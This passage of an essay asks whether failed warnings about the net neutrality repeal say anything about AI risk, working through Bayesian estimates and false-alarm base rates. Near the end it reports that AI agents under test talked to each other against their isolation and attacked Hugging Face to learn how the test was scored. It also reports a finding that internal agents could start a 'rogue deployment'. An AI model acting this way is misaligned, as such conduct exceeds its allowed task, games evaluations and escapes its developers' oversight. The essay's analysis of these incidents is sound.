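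In 2021 AT&T suspended its zero-rating programmes, which critics had attacked, and publicly gave California's law as the reason. It suspended them in other states too, because internet traffic crosses state borders. This is the defenders' best evidence that a state law changed a large ISP's behaviour.

California's law cannot explain why ISPs did not block websites between 2018 and 2021, because the state was not enforcing it then. For those years, Bode has to rely mostly on the threat of new federal rules and on laws in smaller states such as Washington. Opponents of regulation cannot easily dismiss the effect of a threat, because Ford's estimate also depends on it. If the prospect of Title II made companies withhold $30 billion a year in investment, it could also have discouraged them from blocking websites.

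### Competition and antitrust law

Pai argues that ISPs never needed such rules. Like Szóka, he points to the years before 2015, when companies invested almost $2 trillion in networks. Customers have also gained more choice since the repeal. T-Mobile and others sell home internet over 5G, Starlink sells it by satellite, and cable companies have upgraded their networks. An ISP that blocked popular websites would lose customers to these rivals. The bargaining power of large content companies, which Downes pointed out, also helps explain why no ISP tried to block Netflix.

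The years before 2015 are an imperfect test of this explanation because the FCC intervened against Madison River and Comcast. Many of the new competitors became widely available only after 2018, so they explain the later years of calm better than the first ones.

The Wehe results are also awkward for Pai. All four national mobile carriers slowed video, even though they competed for customers. Li and colleagues detected no throttling at Comcast, although many homes had little choice of fixed-line ISP. Competition may even have encouraged the mobile carriers to slow video, if customers preferred a cheap plan with lower-quality video. Mobile networks also have less capacity to spare than fixed-line networks.

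The effect of antitrust law is harder to assess. Like state law, it could deter an ISP from blocking a competitor even if nobody ever brought a case. But Pai cites no antitrust or FTC action against an ISP that would show this deterrence.

### How much the calm proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the explanation matters. Suppose someone gives even odds that net neutrality rules are needed to keep ISPs from doing serious harm. If the rules are not needed, several years without visible harm are very likely, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If they are needed, the same outcome is unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.2.

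The calm is 4.75 times as probable if rules are unnecessary as if they are needed (0.95 divided by 0.2). Applying this likelihood ratio to even odds gives 4.75 to 1, so the person should now be 83 percent confident that ISPs do not need rules.

But if state laws and the threat of federal rules were restraining ISPs, the calm would have been fairly likely even if ISPs do need rules. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the likelihood ratio to about 1.6 and the final confidence to 61 percent. Someone who began at 20 percent would reach 54 percent using 0.2, but 28 percent using 0.6.

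The calm is therefore evidence for the repeal supporters' view under either set of numbers, but the strength of that evidence differs greatly between them. It would not be evidence for either side if the state laws and the threat had restrained ISPs so well that calm was equally likely under both hypotheses. "No visible harm" also overstates the calm, because carriers slowed video and AT&T favoured its own television service during this period.

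### What would separate the explanations

The Sixth Circuit's ruling in January 2025 allows a better test. The FCC can no longer easily restore its rules, so ISPs have less to fear in states without a net neutrality law. If Bode is right, they should start to favour their own services or charge websites in those states, but not in California. If competition was restraining them, they should behave the same way in states with and without such a law. Li and colleagues provide a baseline for throttling, since the differences they found between states in 2018 looked like random noise.

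AT&T's decision in 2021 shows why this comparison could mislead. If a large ISP follows California's law everywhere, customers in other states benefit too, and researchers would find no difference between states even though the law was working. Small ISPs that operate in only one state would make a better comparison.

Federal grants may provide another test. Arielle Roth, who heads the agency that runs a $42.45 billion broadband programme, announced in October 2025 that states taking the money must exempt the ISPs it funds from net neutrality laws. Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* quotes her as saying that the exemption covers an ISP's whole territory within the state. Paul Goodman, a lawyer for the Center for Accessible Technology, calculated that it could last up to 14 years.

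Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that California was the last state to accept its grant, taking $1.4 billion in November 2026 while disputing the conditions. The state's utilities commission wrote that the grant terms do not override state law, but Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that federal officials had not changed their position. An ISP in California may still fear a lawsuit while the dispute lasts, so a state that accepts the exemption would provide a cleaner test. Researchers there could compare the same ISP before and after its exemption, and with ISPs in the state that received no grant. If exempt ISPs soon began to block or slow their rivals, that would support Bode and van Schewick, while several years without change would support Pai.

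## Whether the broadband record lowers the odds of harm from AI

Even if the critics were wrong about the repeal, and ISPs would have behaved well without state laws or the threat of new federal rules, anyone who applies the lesson to AI still has to explain why a mistaken forecast about broadband makes harm from AI less likely.

### What one false alarm can prove

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the dangers of AI seriously, tried to make sense of this kind of argument in a 2024 essay on his site, Astral Codex Ten. Someone online had argued that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, which Alexander called a "coffeepocalypse". He did not discuss net neutrality, but he complained that people often argue this way from old fears, such as overpopulation and global cooling.

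He thought the coffee story might show that worried people can be wrong. That would refute someone who was completely certain of disaster, but hardly anyone is. A single case also doesn't show how likely such an error is, just as one person's lottery win gives nobody else a reason to expect to win.

The story might also work as a reminder. People who hear about coffee may recall the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that such fears are usually unfounded. But they could just as well recall tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed many people before the public worried enough about them. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had shown this. Thierer's account of pundits' incentives gives a reason to expect many false alarms, but companies gain from reassuring the public about their products,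 which is a reason to expect neglected dangers too.

Alexander also considered whether the coffee story could be one small piece of evidence among many, like the quality of Russia's tanks in a forecast of the war in Ukraine. He concluded that its weight depends on how the speaker found it. It would be slight evidence if it came from an unbiased survey of past fears, but almost none if the speaker went looking for false alarms, because everyone already knew that at least one existed.

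People on Alexander's side of the debate make similar arguments. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell uses the story to warn against being certain that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander admitted that he had accepted this argument without noticing that it had the same weakness.

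Net neutrality is a better example than coffee because the predictions are recent, concern digital technology, and came from the same political and media system as today's debate about AI. If that system produces false alarms, failed predictions from 2017 are some evidence about its reliability today.

### How far one more case moves an estimate

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much weight such evidence could have. Suppose someone thinks that a prominent warning about technology has a 10 percent chance of being right, and is about as confident in that estimate as if they had followed ten warnings and seen one come true. A Beta(1,9) distribution can represent this view, with the first number counting true warnings and the second false alarms. The estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both, or 1/10.

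Under a Beta(1,9) prior, the starting estimate is 10 percent, and each false alarm adds one to the second number. The estimate falls to 1/11, or 9.1 percent, after one false alarm and to 1/20, or 5 percent, after ten. Someone with a firmer opinion would move less. A Beta(10,90) prior also starts at 10 percent, but one false alarm lowers it only to 9.9 percent.

Lowering the probability of harm from 10 to 9.1 percent rarely changes a decision. A precaution that would fully prevent a harm is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the precaution. The drop therefore reverses the decision only if the cost is between 9.1 and 10 percent of the size of the harm. Ten false alarms would matter much more because they would halve the precaution's expected benefit.

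The predictions that dozens of people made about the repeal should count as roughly one case, because they all concerned one decision by one agency and so were largely right or wrong together. Advocates of light regulation therefore need a long list of other cases, such as the one Thierer compiled, and the calculation works only if whoever made the list did not pick the cases for their outcome.

### Who chose the cases

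Lists of false alarms can get much shorter when someone checks them. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a health or environmental risk that did not exist.

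A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US limits on food irradiation, and a response to a maize disease that never returned on a large scale. About a third of the cases were real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled.

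The count does not show that only four warnings in 88 are false, because Hansen and Tickner were studying excessive regulation and excluded alarms that never led to regulation. The excluded cases include the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles vaccine and autism, which most people would call false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also concluded that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. But the agency had chosen only ignored warnings for its earlier volume of case studies, so both sides of this argument rely on selected examples.

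Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the 2015 net neutrality rules would probably be an unsettled case. The FCC regulated, but nobody has enough evidence about slow erosion to be highly confident that there was no risk.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had listed as public controversies in a 1977 book, and checked them against what scientists had learned since. He judged 18 (58 percent) valid and 13 mistaken. If someone used those counts to estimate how often warnings are valid, one more false alarm would lower the estimate from 58 to 56 percent.

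The warnings Mazur studied were about health, so the figure may not apply to communications policy or AI. Still, the starting estimate matters far more than the net neutrality case. The gap between 10 and 58 percent is about fifty times as large as the change one false alarm makes to the 10 percent estimate.

### How the two cases differ

Even a fair list of past technologies is informative about AI only if AI resembles them. Broadband and AI differ in who issues the warnings, what would cause the harm, whether anyone could undo it, and how much experience people have with the technology without special rules.

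Politicians, campaign groups and celebrities made most of the famous predictions about net neutrality. In Mazur's sample, warnings from government officials and citizens' groups proved right less often than reports of ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions. Some AI warnings come from researchers and some from campaigners, and many come from the heads of companies that build the systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed this.

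Some supporters of regulation doubt these executives' motives, as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues did. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) described the executives' warnings as misdirection that hides their reluctance to restrain themselves, and pointed out that Amodei could slow down his own company. But Barrett wants Congress to write rules at once, so distrust of the people who issue a warning is compatible with supporting regulation as well as opposing it.

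Critics expected ISPs to cause harm through deliberate business decisions. An ISP that blocked a website would know it was doing so, and customers or a regulator could press it to stop. Some harm from AI is also deliberate, as when a company or a criminal misuses a system. In other cases, an AI system does something its developer neither chose nor noticed. Competition and public pressure may have kept ISPs from blocking websites, but they can't directly deter behaviour that a company doesn't know about. They can only give the company a reason to be careful beforehand.

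Advocates of permissionless innovation reply that the developer can still be held liable in court. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argued in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law on fraud, injury and contracts can handle new technologies because the wrongs they involve are familiar. This reply works best when a victim can identify the responsible company and money can compensate for the damage.

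### Extreme stakes

An ISP that slows a rival's video can stop the next day, although a start-up that failed in the meantime may not come back. Nobody could reverse human extinction, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that society cannot approach such risks by "trial-and-error", the method that permissionless innovation depends on. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) relies on a similar principle, that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before they take a risk seriously.

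Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, replied that the danger of trial and error does not automatically make precaution the right default. Bostrom had written that stopping technological development would require a near-total halt to invention worldwide, and Thierer thought such a halt would itself be a catastrophe.

A more general version of this objection is that if even a tiny probability of a large enough imagined loss justifies any restriction, the same reasoning would ban almost anything that someone could connect to a disaster. Alexander accepted that this is a problem and wrote that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning stops being valid. The objection works only against arguments that rest on the size of the loss and give no evidence that the loss is reasonably likely. Taking a risk seriously can also mean paying for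 research or testing, which costs much less than a ban.

Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. In a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he wrote that it is most justifiable when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. In his 2023 study, he applied this standard to autonomous weapons and thought some precautionary regulation of them might be necessary. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about which AI risks meet the standard than about the principle, and the net neutrality case cannot settle which risks do.

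Thierer also argued that controls on AI would be harder to enforce than those on nuclear weapons, because code and computing power are much easier to obtain than uranium. This is a good objection to a global ban, but it also weakens the case for waiting, since a government that finds a dangerous capability late may be unable to stop its spread.

Early rules can be hard to reverse too. Dickinson warned that such rules can fix early designs in place and protect established companies, and that slow procedures keep agencies from updating them. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) gives nuclear power and advanced aviation as examples of technologies that regulation held back for decades. The 2015 net neutrality rules are a counterexample, since the FCC removed them after three years.

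### A safe record

Americans had used broadband for years before 2015, mostly without interference from ISPs. In 2017, someone who doubted the predictions could point to this experience, which was better evidence than any general theory about panics.

AI has a shorter record than broadband, and it covers systems that were less capable than the newest ones. Years of mostly harmless chatbots are weak evidence about agents that can run commands on other computers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* argues that the most important technological risks may not have had any visible effects yet. It also suggests that good governance may have reduced the dangers of the past two centuries. If so, the safe record of older technologies is partly due to regulation, much as state laws may explain some of the calm after the repeal.

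Thierer would answer that every new technology lacks a record of safety, and that nobody can build that record without being allowed to try the technology. This is a strong objection to requiring developers to prove complete safety, but a weaker one to limited trials or outside testing, which would let a record develop while keeping early mistakes small.

### Specific and dated warnings

If AI warnings are to escape the fate of the net neutrality predictions, people need to be able to check them. In December 2018, a year after the FCC's vote, a writer on Thierer's blog asked critics of the repeal to risk their reputations on forecasts. The post, Technology Liberation Front's *If you’re worried about net neutrality, put your reputation on the line* (2018), set out four events to check three years later:

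- An ISP with more than a million subscribers explicitly blocks political speech.
- Such an ISP explicitly throttles a content site.
- Such an ISP demands extra payment from a content site, apart from ordinary negotiations over carrying traffic.
- From January 2019, consumer prices for internet services rise faster than prices in general.

These predictions are far better than "the end of the internet as we know it", but the item on throttling shows how hard it is to word a prediction so that both sides would agree on whether it came true. Mobile carriers were already slowing video when the post appeared, but the two sides could still have argued about whether this was "explicit".

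The same demand is reasonable for AI. According to Barrett, a former Anthropic employee said in September 2026 that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. That warning has a date, but because it says only "could", humanity's survival past 2030 would not refute it. A bet on extinction doesn't work, because the person who predicted it could never collect. Forecasters can instead name events they would expect on the way to a catastrophe.

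METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, came closer to this in the first half of 2026, when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR specified the behaviour and the companies, but it was judging existing systems and did not forecast when such an event would happen.

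### Whether the same people raised both alarms

The failed predictions would count for more if the people who made them were now the people warning about AI, but there is at least one prominent counterexample. In December 2017, *Links 12/17* (2017), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, relayed an offer from someone identified only as "Buck", who wanted to hear concrete predictions of how the repeal would make the world worse and was willing to spend at least $1,000 betting on them. In the same post, Alexander vouched for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe.

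A writer who was worried about AI gave space to a sceptic about net neutrality, but one blog post can't show how common this was. Finding out would require taking a list of the repeal's critics and checking what each of them later wrote about AI. Thierer's argument about incentives does not depend on whether those critics also worried about AI.

The poll Alexander cited also does not support his claim that top economists "generally favor repealing Net Neutrality". That poll, the Clark Center's *Net Neutrality II*, asked a panel of 45 economists whether it is a good idea to let companies that send video or other content pay ISPs for faster or better delivery. Twenty agreed or strongly agreed, 16 were uncertain, 5 disagreed, and 4 had no opinion or did not answer.

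The poll also came too early to be about the repeal, since Quartz's *Economists voted against a net neutrality principle in 2014* dates it to the year before the FCC adopted the rules. The economists' opinions also shifted. Chicago Booth's *Economists Take Sides on Net Neutrality* noted that seven months earlier, only 9 percent of the panel had supported letting ISPs charge content companies. David Autor of MIT, who voted for paid delivery in 2014, later told Quartz that he was probably in favour of keeping the rules. The poll does show that few of these economists thought fast lanes were clearly harmful, so the critics who feared them were not repeating an expert consensus.

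### AI harms in late 2026

At least one of the many feared harms from AI that Price could describe in 2024 as things that might never happen has since happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

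They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

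Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR had documented across the major AI companies.

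People disagreed about what the incident meant. A week after OpenAI announced it, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The METR investigation, published four weeks later, partly supports this view, since the agents were pursuing a test result and showed no wider ambition. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, instead wrote in *The Daily Dish* that action by Congress seemed overdue and that doing nothing no longer looked tenable.

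The break-in, AI-assisted fraud and AI-assisted cyberattacks are harms that have already happened. Thierer and Price accept rules against demonstrated harms, so they can't dismiss these as hypothetical, although they may still think existing law is enough. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI remain predictions. The incident makes one step towards them more credible, because it shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate against their developer's intentions without the developer knowing. It does not show that such agents would seek power, or that people would fail to stop them.

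Direct evidence of this kind can easily outweigh the broadband case. In the calculation that began at 10 percent, one false alarm lowered the odds that a warning is right from 1:9 to 1:10. Evidence that is 1.11 times as probable if the warning is right as if it is wrong would cancel that change. Cancelling ten false alarms would take a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1. Whether the Hugging Face incident reaches either figure for a warning of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. The answer depends on how AI agents behave and how well their developers can control them, and the history of broadband is not evidence about either.
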